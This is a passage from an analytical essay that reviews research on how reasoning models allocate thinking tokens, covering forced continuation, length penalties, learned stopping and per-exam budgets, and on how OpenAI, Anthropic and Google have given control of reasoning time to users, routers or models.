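The original Qwen model scored 26.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning it to produce s1-32B raised the score to 50.0 per cent, and forcing the model to continue reasoning raised it to 56.7 per cent, with an average of about 7,300 thinking tokens. The second gain is only two questions out of 30. Accuracy had levelled off by the time the software had blocked the model from stopping six times, and beyond that the model could fall into repetitive loops. Majority votes over up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model were always less accurate than s1-32B.

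Forcing helped a little but used more tokens, so it does not show that a fixed rule beats the model's own choice with the same number of tokens. Softer methods of control worked worse. When the prompt stated a token limit, the model could not count its tokens reliably. When the researchers limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total number of tokens hardly changed.

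Later work found that forcing a model to keep thinking is a poor use of a large token budget. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared three rules, each with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Splitting the tokens among several independent chains of thought gave about 22 per cent higher accuracy than repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more, and about 47 per cent higher than holding its thinking to an exact length. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) discusses one reason: a model may already have the right answer, abandon it while checking, and follow a longer path to a wrong one.

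That paper also reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average. This is probably because a model finishes quickly when it starts well and keeps going when it has trouble, so shortening every answer would not make them all correct. By contrast, OpenAI's rule for o3 was to submit the programs that had used the most computation. The extra work in those attempts may have included testing, which is more useful than doubt.

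### Skipping the thinking

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on R1's transcripts, without its usual thinking. They filled its thinking section with a sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so the model went straight to writing out its solution.

On AMC 2023, another mathematics contest, the model scored 51.3 per cent when it skipped the thinking and 28.9 per cent when it thought first, with a limit of 700 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking first gave better results on a single attempt. Skipping it was still better at that length when the model had two or more attempts and only one had to be correct (pass@2 and above).

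The comparison at the 700-token limit is unfair to self-directed reasoning. The model had learned to think for thousands of tokens and did not know about the limit, so it had to answer from an unfinished thought. The result shows that a model trained to reason at length adapts badly to a limit it can't anticipate, but a model trained with short limits might reason well within them.

Ma and colleagues also combined several answers, giving more weight to those the model was more confident in. With 3,500 tokens per answer, skipping the thinking scored 50.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 46.7 per cent for thinking first, a difference of one question. With 2,400 tokens per answer on AMC 2023, skipping scored 85.0 per cent and thinking first scored 77.5 per cent. Skipping the thinking worked best on formal proofs, which a program can check. There it matched the accuracy of full-length thinking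 with a quarter of the tokens, and with a seventh of the delay because the attempts ran at the same time.

For these proofs, a fixed rule beat the model's own long deliberation by a wide margin. But the rule was applied to a model that had already learned from R1. On AIME and the proof benchmarks, an ordinary Qwen model of the same size did much worse than the R1-trained model did without thinking. Training had evidently improved the written solutions as well as the deliberation before them, so the gain from reasoning training can't all come from choosing when to continue.

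### Tests at equal tokens or equal computation

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, compared an ordinary model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with the version of Llama 70B trained on R1's transcripts. They gave the ordinary model up to 256 samples per question and tried voting, repeated revision and several more elaborate methods. None matched the reasoning model, even with at least ten times its computation. But with very small computing budgets, the ordinary model with a fixed rule could be the better choice.

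Wang and colleagues also cut the reasoning model's thinking short and found that its accuracy eventually fell to the ordinary model's level. This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that their model did well without thinking. The results probably differ because Ma and colleagues still let the model write a full solution, whereas Wang and colleagues interrupted its thinking and asked it to finish at once.

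Among the rules they tried on reasoning models, a simple majority vote generally did best, and repeated revision did worse. They suggest that outside feedback distracts these models from a good line of reasoning. They did not test separately trained judges, which had helped o1 more than voting did.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, a paper by ByteDance researchers, has the best test at equal token counts. It compares three stages of one 36-billion-parameter model on 456 hard programming problems. The first stage had only learned to imitate about 6,000 examples, the second had also learned by reinforcement to judge programs, and the third had then learned by reinforcement to write them. A single answer was right about 20 per cent of the time at the first stage, 26 per cent at the second and 38 per cent at the third. The researchers also measured how often at least one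 of several answers was right, with up to 256 answers per problem.

This measure strongly favours the rule, since it assumes a perfect judge and ignores the compute that judging would take. The model trained to write programs still did best at every token budget. With 256 answers it solved about 73 per cent of the problems, against 57 to 59 per cent for the other two. By contrast, Yue and colleagues had found that base models caught up after enough attempts. The ByteDance team suggests that programming has a wider range of solutions, so reinforcement learning may have more to discover.

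I think this is the strongest evidence for the capability claim, although the training may have taught the model new programming techniques as well as better control. The same paper is also good evidence for outside rules. The researchers built a loop in which the model wrote a program, judged it eight times, and revised it if any verdict was negative. The loop raised the model's accuracy from 34 to 49 per cent, using about 160,000 tokens per problem. Independent attempts ranked by the same judgments reached 45 per cent. Sixteen parallel loops of up to sixteen rounds each reached 61 per cent, but used 7.6 million tokens per problem, more than 100 times as many as a single answer.

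In this system, engineers set the maximum number of rounds and the conditions for stopping early, while the model decides whether a program is correct and how to repair it. The model's judgment of correctness was the weak point. In a test with eight attempts per problem and no revision, the model selected a correct program for about 48 per cent of problems, although 54 per cent had at least one correct program among the eight.

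### When backtracking is worth its cost

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) isolated one kind of self-direction, backtracking, by training small models from scratch. Some models learned from records of a search program that tried options, hit dead ends and went back. Others learned only from correct solutions and made many attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct (pass@k). Both kinds of model had the same amount of computation for each problem.

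Backtracking lost on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, and won on Sudoku. The lengths of the puzzles suggest a reason. Suppose a solution takes m steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Independent attempts that always run to the end need, on average,

m / p^m steps,

while a model that notices each mistake at once and retries that step needs only

m / p steps.

If each step is correct with probability p = 0.9, a three-step puzzle such as Countdown with four numbers takes an average of 4.1 steps by repeated attempts and 3.3 by backtracking, so backtracking saves little. A 60-step puzzle, comparable to the hard Sudoku grids with about 60 empty cells, takes about 33,000 steps by repeated attempts and 67 by backtracking. Real models don't detect every mistake immediately, so the true advantage of backtracking is much smaller.

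Backtracking also has a cost that a count of tokens leaves out. In a standard language model, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so this part of the computation grows with the square of the length. One chain of L tokens costs in proportion to L², while k separate chains with the same total length cost

k × (L/k)² = L²/k.

A test at equal computation is therefore harder on long chains of thought than a test at equal tokens.

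The backtracking model was also held back on Countdown because it copied the inefficient search in its training examples. When Qin and colleagues trained both models further with GRPO, the backtracking model improved at every compute budget and found better strategies than those it had been shown. The other model got better at single answers but lost some of its advantage from repeated sampling. The backtracking model thus benefited when it could learn from reward how to search, instead of only imitating examples. This fits Gwern's learning claim well, but the models had only 17 million and 38 million parameters, and they trained on puzzles whose answers could be checked perfectly.

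### Tests at equal price or equal speed

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured cost in money, not time. They tested five cheap reasoning models on 350 tasks and counted the cost of every model call, including calls to judge answers. Five of the eleven earlier studies they surveyed left out these judging calls, which makes fixed rules that use a judge look cheaper than they are.

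Each model first answered on its own, with a generous token limit. It then worked under rules that allowed twice or four times that limit. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the single answer, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Two attempts, 2× limit | Three attempts and a judge, 4× limit | Critique and revision, 4× limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
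| Using apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Using a computer terminal | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

For the app and terminal tasks, where actions can't easily be undone, the first two rules were to compare two or four plans and carry out only one. The third rule, which only two models used, was to review progress every two steps.

The large loss in programming came mostly from a fault in the procedure. The judge often returned no usable choice, and the rule then submitted nothing. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples gained 6.8 points and cost less because it needed no judge. Many of the losses on app tasks also came from missing plans or badly formatted choices, so they are weak evidence on whether comparing plans helps. The loss from regular reviews is more informative. DeepSeek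 V4.1 Flash completed 78 of the 160 app tasks on its own and only 55 with a review every two steps.

The gains cost extra, so Yang and colleagues also tested whether a cheap model with a rule could replace a stronger model answering once. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 problems alone, at about 5 cents each, and 52 with three attempts and a judge, at about 18 cents each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one answer, at about 10 cents each. DeepSeek's off-peak discount lowers the cost of its three attempts to about 9 cents, close to Opus's cost. In programming, Flash alone solved 99 of 100 problems for about a cent each, and no rule improved on that.

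At standard prices, a single self-directed answer was usually better value. This helps customers, but it is only indirect evidence for Gwern's prediction, because Opus and Flash differ in much more than how they control their reasoning. Yang and colleagues also did not train or instruct any model to use the doubled or quadrupled limit in one longer answer. Their results therefore show what a rule adds to a reasoning model at extra cost, but not how well the model could have done by directing its own reasoning at that same cost.

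Some recent systems combine fixed rules with self-directed reasoning. *HeavySkill* (2026) has a model write several independent chains of thought, then read them all and reason to a final answer. A rule sets the number of chains, but the model decides what to take from each. With strong models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-Thinking, this method often beat a majority vote over the separate answers and came close to perfect scores on several benchmarks. Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit in mathematics. A judge chose correctly on 186 sets of answers, and a vote, which takes no extra computation, did so on 182, a difference that could be due to chance.

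Parallel attempts become more attractive when speed matters more than money. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one long chain used fewer tokens than a majority vote to reach a given accuracy on MATH500, but that the vote could reach it 1.6 times as fast.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would train two reasoning models from one base model, using the same problems and the same amount of reinforcement learning. One would set the length of its own reasoning. The other would have to use the same number of tokens on every question throughout training, so that it learned to use that length well and was not cut off suddenly, as Ma and colleagues' model was. Researchers would compare both with the base model itself, paired with the best outside rule they could find on a separate set of problems.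 All three would have the same average budget, including the computation used by any judge, and the researchers would repeat the test at several budgets.

A cheaper check needs no new training. Researchers could record how many tokens the self-directed model uses on each question, shuffle those numbers among the questions, and make the model work to the shuffled lengths. If a_i(n) is its accuracy on question i with n tokens, n_i is the length it chose, and m_i is the length it received in the shuffle, the benefit of matching effort to the question is

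(1/N) Σ_i [a_i(n_i) − a_i(m_i)],

where N is the number of questions. Suppose half the questions need 2,000 tokens and half need 10,000. A model that chooses perfectly solves them all with an average of 6,000. With shuffled lengths, half of the hard questions get too few tokens and the score falls to 75 per cent. With exactly 6,000 tokens for every question, it falls to 50 per cent. Interruptions would exaggerate the benefit in practice, which is why the model trained at a fixed length is also necessary.

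If the base model with a rule did as well as the self-directed model, the capability claim would be false. If the self-directed model beat the base model but only matched the one trained at a fixed length, training would have improved the model's reasoning, but choosing how long to reason would have added no benefit. Gwern's specific forecast about adaptive computation would then be wrong, even though both trained models would still be choosing what to work on next. The problems should include some that the base model almost never solves, because Snell and colleagues' rules helped least on those and Gwern expects the most valuable gains there.

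## How well do models judge when to stop and where to spend effort?

A model that chooses its own effort saves computation only if it chooses well, and its training may not have rewarded it for doing so. R1-Zero's reward left out the per-step penalty that Gwern calls for in his footnote. If a model like that reasons for too long, it may be unable to judge when to stop, or it may have learned that stopping early brings no extra reward.

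### A price for each step

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, put such a charge into practice. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and normally updates its internal state once per item. Graves let the network repeat the update. After each repetition, an extra output called the halting unit gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves on once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Training then minimises

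L + τ Σ_t (N_t + R_t),

where L is the error on the task, N_t is the number of updates the network makes on item t, and τ is the price of an update. R_t is what remains of 1 after subtracting every halting number except the last. The formula includes it because N_t changes only in whole steps, which gives gradual training nothing to follow, whereas R_t changes smoothly. If the halting numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three updates, R_t is 0.2, and the charge is 3.2τ.

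One task was to tell whether a list contained an odd or an even number of ones. A network that made only one update was wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the new method and a penalty on extra updates of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5 per cent. This shows that extra updates helped, but not that letting the network choose their number helped, because the comparison network made no extra updates. In a test of predicting text, the method brought no large gain in accuracy, though the network made more updates where the text was harder to predict, such as at the spaces between words.

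The time penalty τ was hard to set because the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to it, and Graves saw no obvious way to choose a good value without knowing the financial cost of both computing and errors. In his essay, Gwern imagines a service where both costs are known. Customers upload their data with a "monetary loss function", and the company's network balances that loss against the cost of processors.

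Networks can also exploit a badly designed penalty on computation. When Graves penalized the expected number of steps instead of the total, the networks learned to put almost all of their halting probability on the first step and then keep running with very little added penalty. The networks made the values from the last step so large that these values dominated the output despite that step's low halting probability.

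These networks learned when to stop without any reinforcement learning. Graves made the output a weighted average over all the steps, so gradient descent could adjust the halting unit directly. He avoided random stopping decisions because their noise builds up over a long series. A reasoning model stops by either producing a particular token or not, so its developers can't use the same averaging. The original example of adaptive computation therefore supports penalizing computation, but not the claim that reinforcement is the best way to learn control.

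### Carrying on after the answer

*Overthinking* is the usual name for reasoning past the point where it helps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1's accuracy first rises with the length of its reasoning, then drops considerably for extremely long chains of thought. The best length varies by problem.

Models tend to reason longer and make more mistakes on hard problems, so a fair test of whether longer reasoning hurts accuracy compares several answers to the same question. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites two such comparisons. On AIME 2025 problems with both right and wrong answers, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong in 72 per cent of cases. On two sets of contest problems, the shortest answers from the model QwQ-32B were 2 percentage points more accurate than randomly chosen ones and used 31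 per cent fewer tokens. Even in these comparisons, a bad start may have caused both the extra length and the wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues therefore used a more direct measure, the step at which the correct answer first appears. In one case, a model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. More than half of the correct responses they examined continued after reaching the answer. They tested three models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, and the stronger and more heavily trained ones were not noticeably better at stopping.

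Some of that extra work may have been worth doing. Unlike the researchers, the model had no answer key to confirm that its answer was right, and 452 tokens of checking can catch a mistake. At the invented prices used earlier, $10 for a million tokens and $1 for a right answer, the extra tokens cost about 0.45 cents. They are worth buying if they raise the chance of a right answer by half a percentage point. Judging whether a model has reasoned for too long requires a price for tokens and a value for the answer, and most reasoning models were trained without either.

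### A signal that ordinary sampling misses

Huang and colleagues also argue that models implicitly know when to stop, and that the usual way of generating text, one token at a time, hides it. The researchers instead wrote a search program that keeps four partial chains of thought. At each step it considers the likely next tokens for every chain and keeps the four extended chains with the highest average confidence,

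Φ = (1/k) Σ_i log π(y_i | q, y_1, …, y_{i−1}),

where q is the question, y_i is the i-th token, k is the number of tokens so far, and π is the probability the model gives to a token. The search ends when the tag that closes the reasoning appears among the likely next tokens of a chain.

They tried this on 100 problems from MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers. Ordinary sampling got 84 per cent right with an average of 3,419 tokens. The search got 92 per cent right, and the answers it returned averaged 2,609 tokens.

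A variant of the search ranked chains by the probability of the newest token alone and scored only 79 per cent because it often stopped too soon. Its score rose to 89 per cent when it had to wait until the closing tag ranked higher among the candidates. The same requirement made almost no difference to the original search, because in chains with a high overall probability, the closing tag usually ranked first as soon as it appeared. Keeping more chains made the answers shorter and more accurate, up to a point. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model already assigns higher probabilities to short, sound chains with a definite end. Ordinary sampling tends to miss them because the closing tag can look unlikely when the software considers only the next token.

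The evidence is suggestive, but the gain is eight problems out of 100, and ordinary sampling was run with high randomness, which probably lowered its score. The search also used more computation than the length of its answers suggests, because it generated four chains of about 2,200 tokens each. With the written solution, the total is roughly 9,000 tokens, two to three times as many as ordinary sampling used.

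It is also generous to say that the model "knows" when to stop. Its probabilities contain information about when to stop, but a program outside the model had to extract it, and the model gains no control until it acts on that information itself. Training may teach it to do so. Huang and colleagues added chains found by a related search to the groups of attempts in reinforcement learning, and report that the resulting models gave more accurate and more concise answers on six mathematics benchmarks without any search.

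### Many questions, one budget

Stopping at the right moment matters more when other work is waiting. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. Each question showed its point value. The prompt stated the limit and told the model to maximise its total score. The model could answer in any order, skip questions and come back to them.

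Allocating effort well can mean skipping a question. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens to answer four questions. The first is worth 2 points and takes 5,000 tokens, and the other three are each worth 10 points and take 2,000 tokens. If the model works in order, it earns 2 points and has too few tokens left for another question. If it skips the first question, it earns 30 points. If it splits the budget equally, it earns nothing, because 1,500 tokens aren't enough for any of the questions.

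Fan and colleagues tested seven models: two Qwen models trained on R1's answers, with 7 and 14 billion parameters; three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion; and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They tested none of the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems. The table shows rank correlations averaged over the seven models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlations for position control for difficulty, and vice versa.

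| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Tokens spent and points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and put less effort into the later ones, especially in long exams. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80 per cent of the questions in a 5-question exam and 40 per cent in a 20-question exam. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on about 4.5 questions in a 10-question exam and 4.7 in a 20-question exam.

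The models spent more tokens on harder questions, but this relationship weakened as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models react to difficulty when they meet it rather than planning for it. A model partway through a hard question keeps going whether or not the budget allows it.

The weak response to points matters most for Gwern's prediction, because a system that weighs effort against results should work harder when a right answer is worth more. In this part of the experiment, each question was randomly assigned a value of 1 to 15 points, regardless of difficulty or position, and that value made almost no difference to how many tokens were used.

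To check whether the models picked good questions, the researchers let each one try every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They then ranked the questions by points per token, giving zero to any that the model still got wrong. In 10-question exams with points assigned at random and the easiest questions first, the questions the models worked on overlapped with the best ones by 59 per cent, the overlap expected by chance, and with the earliest ones by 76 per cent. The models spent about a third of all reasoning tokens on questions that the same model had failed with the larger budget.

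Telling the models to plan their effort made them spread it more evenly and cover more of the exam. In 20-question exams, the smaller models' coverage rose from 40 to 54 per cent. But they still mostly followed the order of the exam, and they responded less to how many points a question was worth, with that measure falling from 0.16 to 0.08.

When the easiest questions carried the most points, putting the hardest questions first lowered the scores of the two strongest models, both DeepSeek-V4 models, by 16 to 19 points on average. The smaller models mostly scored about the same in either order. Not every model followed the given order. Qwen3-32B tended to start from the end of these exams, where the easy, valuable questions were.

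The researchers also compared the models' own allocation with a fixed rule that gave each question an equal share of the budget in a separate prompt. The models did 2.6 points better than the rule with 5 questions, 0.4 points worse with 10, and 5.0 points worse with 20, where all seven models did worse than the rule. This is direct evidence against the capability claim for this kind of task, because a very crude rule beat the models' own allocation with the same budget. However, the rule also benefited from using separate prompts, which keep the questions from interfering with one another.

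A smaller test on predicting the output of short programs had similar results. Four of the models took the questions in nearly the exact order given, and points again had almost no effect. The budget was only about three times what a typical question takes, so no strategy could have covered most of a 20-question exam, which made the choice of questions more important.

There are two reasons not to treat these results as a limit on what models can learn. The reinforcement learning described earlier gives each question its own attempts and its own reward, so spending longer on one question never lowers a model's reward on another. The models also had no running count of the tokens they had used. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model could not reliably count its own tokens, and without a count it is hard to divide effort across questions.

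### Charging for tokens during training

Developers can change the reward to account for how many tokens a model uses. With L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), the user states a token budget in the instructions, and the model decides how to use it. *CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works well only if the user guesses the right budget. Too small a budget can reduce accuracy, and too large a one wastes tokens.

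The simplest way to leave that decision to the model is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Wu and colleagues found that a uniform penalty saves tokens but tends to lower accuracy on hard problems, so their own method, CODA, changes the price with difficulty. It uses the groups of attempts that GRPO already generates. If the model gets more than three-quarters of its attempts at a problem right, CODA treats the problem as easy and reduces the reward for long correct answers. If it gets fewer than a quarter right, CODA treats the problem as hard and increases the reward for long correct answers. Wrong answers always earn zero. The reward for a correct answer is

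r = 1 + 0.2 (w_hard − w_easy) σ,

where σ runs from 0 for an answer much shorter than the others in its group to 1 for one much longer. The weights w_hard and w_easy also run from 0 to 1, and at least one of them is always zero. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, w_easy is 1, so a long answer with σ = 0.8 earns 0.84 and a short one with σ = 0.2 earns 0.96. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from a group like this, but with CODA it teaches the model to be brief.

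The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and the last two columns are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Training | GSM8K, % | Tokens | AIME 2024, % | Tokens | All eight, % | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 92.5 | 825 | 29.6 | 8,077 | 65.5 | 3,546 |
| Uniform length penalty | 92.5 | 391 | 25.4 | 7,327 | 64.4 | 2,773 |
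| CODA | 92.5 | 311 | 29.6 | 8,023 | 65.6 | 2,982 |

CODA removed more than 60 per cent of the tokens on the easy problems and almost none on the hard ones. The uniform penalty lowered the AIME score by only about one question in 30, but it also lowered scores for the 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models. Across the three model sizes, CODA used 15 to 21 per cent fewer tokens on average than ordinary GRPO, with slightly higher average accuracy.

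CODA also depends on a well-chosen penalty for computation, as Graves's networks did. Doubling the penalty on easy problems made the models less accurate during training. When the researchers also gave the bonus for length to wrong answers, the models' answers grew much longer without becoming more accurate.

In principle, the same penalty per token should be enough for every problem. A model that stops when the penalty for another token exceeds the expected gain will reason for longer on hard problems, because extra tokens keep helping there. If the right penalty makes a model give up on some hard problems, those answers were not worth the extra tokens. Lowering the penalty on hard problems has the same effect as valuing their answers more highly, and for the hardest ones CODA even rewards length. The model learns to match its effort to difficulty, but the developers have decided in advance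 how much a hard answer is worth.

### Choosing whether to think at all

In other methods, the model commits to an amount of effort before it starts. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response with one of three words: "NoThink" to answer almost at once, "Short" to reason briefly, or "Long" to reason without a limit. Correct answers in "NoThink" and "Short" that are short enough receive a higher reward than correct answers in "Long". During training, an answer that exceeds its mode's limit counts as wrong.

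On MATH-500, the model used 41 per cent fewer tokens than before training (2,811, down from 4,796), and its accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. Token use fell by 76 per cent on GSM8K but by only 12 per cent on AIME problems, nearly all of which need long reasoning. The model chose "NoThink" mostly for the easiest level of MATH-500 problems and "Long" mostly for the hardest, although it was not given the difficulty labels.

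Kassenaar and colleagues also ran a small version of the best test of the capability claim. They trained three more models from the same starting point on the same problems, each restricted to a single mode. A line drawn through the results of these three models suggests that, on MATH-500, a model with fixed effort would need about 27 per cent more tokens to match the accuracy of the model that chose its own mode. That model also had a clear advantage on GSM8K, but on AIME it only matched the line. This supports Gwern's forecast that adaptive networks will be faster at a given accuracy, and it shows that the benefit can be expected when easy and hard problems are mixed together. The evidence comes from one small model trained on one kind of mathematics, and the fixed modes used limits and incentives to control length without setting it exactly.

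The model did not easily learn to choose a mode. Because the choice is a single word, a mode with a slight early advantage gets more practice, earns more reward and soon displaces the others. To prevent this, the researchers forced the model to try every mode at first and adjusted the training signal to favour rarely used ones. An earlier attempt with two modes on Countdown arithmetic puzzles failed within 50 steps whatever settings they used. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and using more tokens did not help with the puzzles the model couldn't solve. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose how much effort to spend only on tasks where that choice changes the result.

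In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size to decide whether to reason and for how long. Its chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem in three attempts rose from 46 to 56 per cent, while its average response became 28 per cent shorter. On GSM-Plus, an easier set, accuracy rose by about 6 points, but responses grew from 590 tokens to 1,052 when one might expect them to shrink. Most of the improvement may come from additional training in mathematics, because DeepScaleR-Preview, which started from the same base and trained on the same problems, scored 58 per cent on AIME 2024 with fewer tokens than When2Think.

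In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models on examples with and without reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning only to the single token that determines whether the model reasons before answering. They estimate that this takes about 2 per cent of the training computation of an earlier method, AdaptThink. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way used 23 per cent fewer tokens on three mathematics benchmarks, but its average accuracy fell to 62.0 per cent, from 78.6 per cent when it always reasoned.

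Their figures allow a simple check on how well the model chose. If it reasons on a random share s of questions, its expected accuracy is

s a_L + (1 − s) a_S,

where a_L is its accuracy when it always reasons and a_S its accuracy when it never does. On AIME 2024 these are 74.4 and 25.4 per cent, and the trained model reasoned 56.4 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would therefore give about 53.0 per cent, and the model scored 52.9. On AIME 2025 it did slightly worse than random choice, and on MATH-500 about 3 points better. The fine-tuning may have changed how well the model does in each style, so the check is rough. It suggests that the model could tell an AIME question from an easier one, since it reasoned about twice as often on AIME, but could not tell which AIME questions needed the reasoning. Kim and colleagues themselves found that the model's confidence in answering directly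 was only weakly related to its accuracy.

In robotics and other control tasks, researchers have trained systems to act and to decide when to stop thinking as part of the same process. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, a different paper with the same main title, describe a system that can refine its picture of a situation in up to eight steps before each action. The task reward trains both the action and the decision to stop, with a penalty for each step. Salla and Stepputtis prove that if only some situations need extra steps, an ideal system that can recognise them beats any schedule that ignores the situation and uses the same average number of steps. For example, if one situation in ten needs eight steps and the rest need one, such a system averages 1.7 steps without losing performance.

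The trained system gained less than this ideal. It averaged 3.3 steps over twelve tasks, beating the best fixed number of steps on seven and trailing it on four. Recognising which situations need more work is the hard part, as it was for the Qwen3 model on AIME.

### Effort that follows value

In all of these language-model experiments, the reward depended on correctness, length and sometimes difficulty. None gave a correct answer more reward for being more useful to the user, so none could teach a model to respond to the value of an answer. The penalty for length was also fixed during training, although the right penalty varies between customers. A model that has learned a single trade-off between accuracy and length will apply it to both homework exercises and medical questions, unless someone instructs or configures it to do otherwise.

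Models have therefore learned a narrower kind of control than Gwern described. Rewarding only accuracy teaches a model to keep working on problems it finds difficult, and adding a penalty for tokens can teach it to finish easy problems quickly. To learn which problems deserve the effort, a model needs a reward that covers several of them at once. Fan and colleagues mention an early attempt, *ROI-Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared token limit, though the models must still take the questions in a fixed order.

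## Who controls thinking time in commercial products, and what buyers chose

A model that has learned one fixed trade-off between accuracy and length has no information about how much a particular customer needs the right answer. The companies that sell reasoning models have therefore had to choose whether the customer, the company or the model decides how much thinking a question deserves. They have changed their minds several times since 2024.

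Those changes are relevant to Gwern's claim about the market. For that claim to be true, reasoning models must sell well, and they must do so because they direct their own computation. High sales alone would establish only the first condition.

### From a choice of model to a token budget

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, ChatGPT users could choose the model but not how long it reasoned. The model determined that, within limits set by OpenAI. OpenAI had its own control over reasoning time from the start, since it reported most of o1's scores at the maximum test-time setting.

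Software developers soon got a rough version of this control through the application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the models. Docker, a software company whose tools connect to many models, lists low, medium and high effort levels for o1 and o3-mini. These levels moved some control from the model to the developer, but the model still chose exactly how long to reason. Developers also could not switch reasoning off, because these older models produced hidden reasoning tokens at every setting.

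Anthropic let developers set a maximum number of thinking tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the first Claude 4 models. The sample request in Anthropic's *Extended thinking* allows 10,000 tokens for thinking and 16,000 in total. The model could stop thinking before it reached the limit, so the developer controlled only the maximum.

As with L1's budgets, the developer has to guess the right amount in advance. With Gemini 2.5, also in 2025, Google let developers either leave the amount to the model, which avoided the guess, or set a limit themselves without changing models. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, the limit could be up to 24,576 tokens on the Flash model or 32,768 on the Pro model. A value of 0 turned thinking off on Flash, and a value of −1 left the amount to the model. If developers set nothing, the model also decided, up to 8,192 tokens.

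### GPT-5's router

In August 2025 OpenAI moved the main decision about thinking time in ChatGPT to a separate program called a router. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes the router as picking between a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. It based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness, which responses users preferred, and when they switched models by hand.

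In one respect this came closer to Gwern's idea than the research on learned stopping did, because people's preferences and switches carry some information about what an answer is worth to them. But the router decided whether to use the reasoning model, which chose how long to think only after it was selected. OpenAI paid for the computation and could adjust the router as it liked.

The launch angered many users, as Goldman reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). Some of the anger was about OpenAI's removal of older models that people had grown attached to, according to Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025). OpenAI soon brought back one of them, GPT-4o, which does not write a long chain of thought before answering, and added a menu with three modes: Auto, Fast and Thinking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected that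 "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

Altman also published rare figures on the use of reasoning models. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted on 10 August, days after the launch, he said that the share of free users who used one each day had risen from less than 1 per cent to 7 per cent. Among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, it had risen from 7 to 24 per cent. Fast Company reported the figure of less than 1 per cent as the share of non-paying users who had queried a reasoning model before GPT-5. Altman's figure was daily, so the share who had ever tried one was probably higher.

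The earlier Plus figure is some evidence against the market claim. These subscribers had already paid for access to reasoning models, yet on a typical day about 93 per cent of them did not use one. Altman did not say whether he was counting all subscribers or only active ones, so some may not have opened ChatGPT that day. Others may have been confused by model names like o3 and o4-mini in the menu. Still, few subscribers chose self-directed reasoning, even though they only had to wait and use part of their usage allowance.

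The later figures are harder to interpret because Altman did not separate users who chose the reasoning model from free users whom the router sent to it. The figures also come from the first days after a launch, when many people try whatever is new.

### The withdrawal of the router for free users

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. They would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, by default unless they selected Thinking from a menu. This moved control from the company's router to the user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it made the change "to maximize choice".

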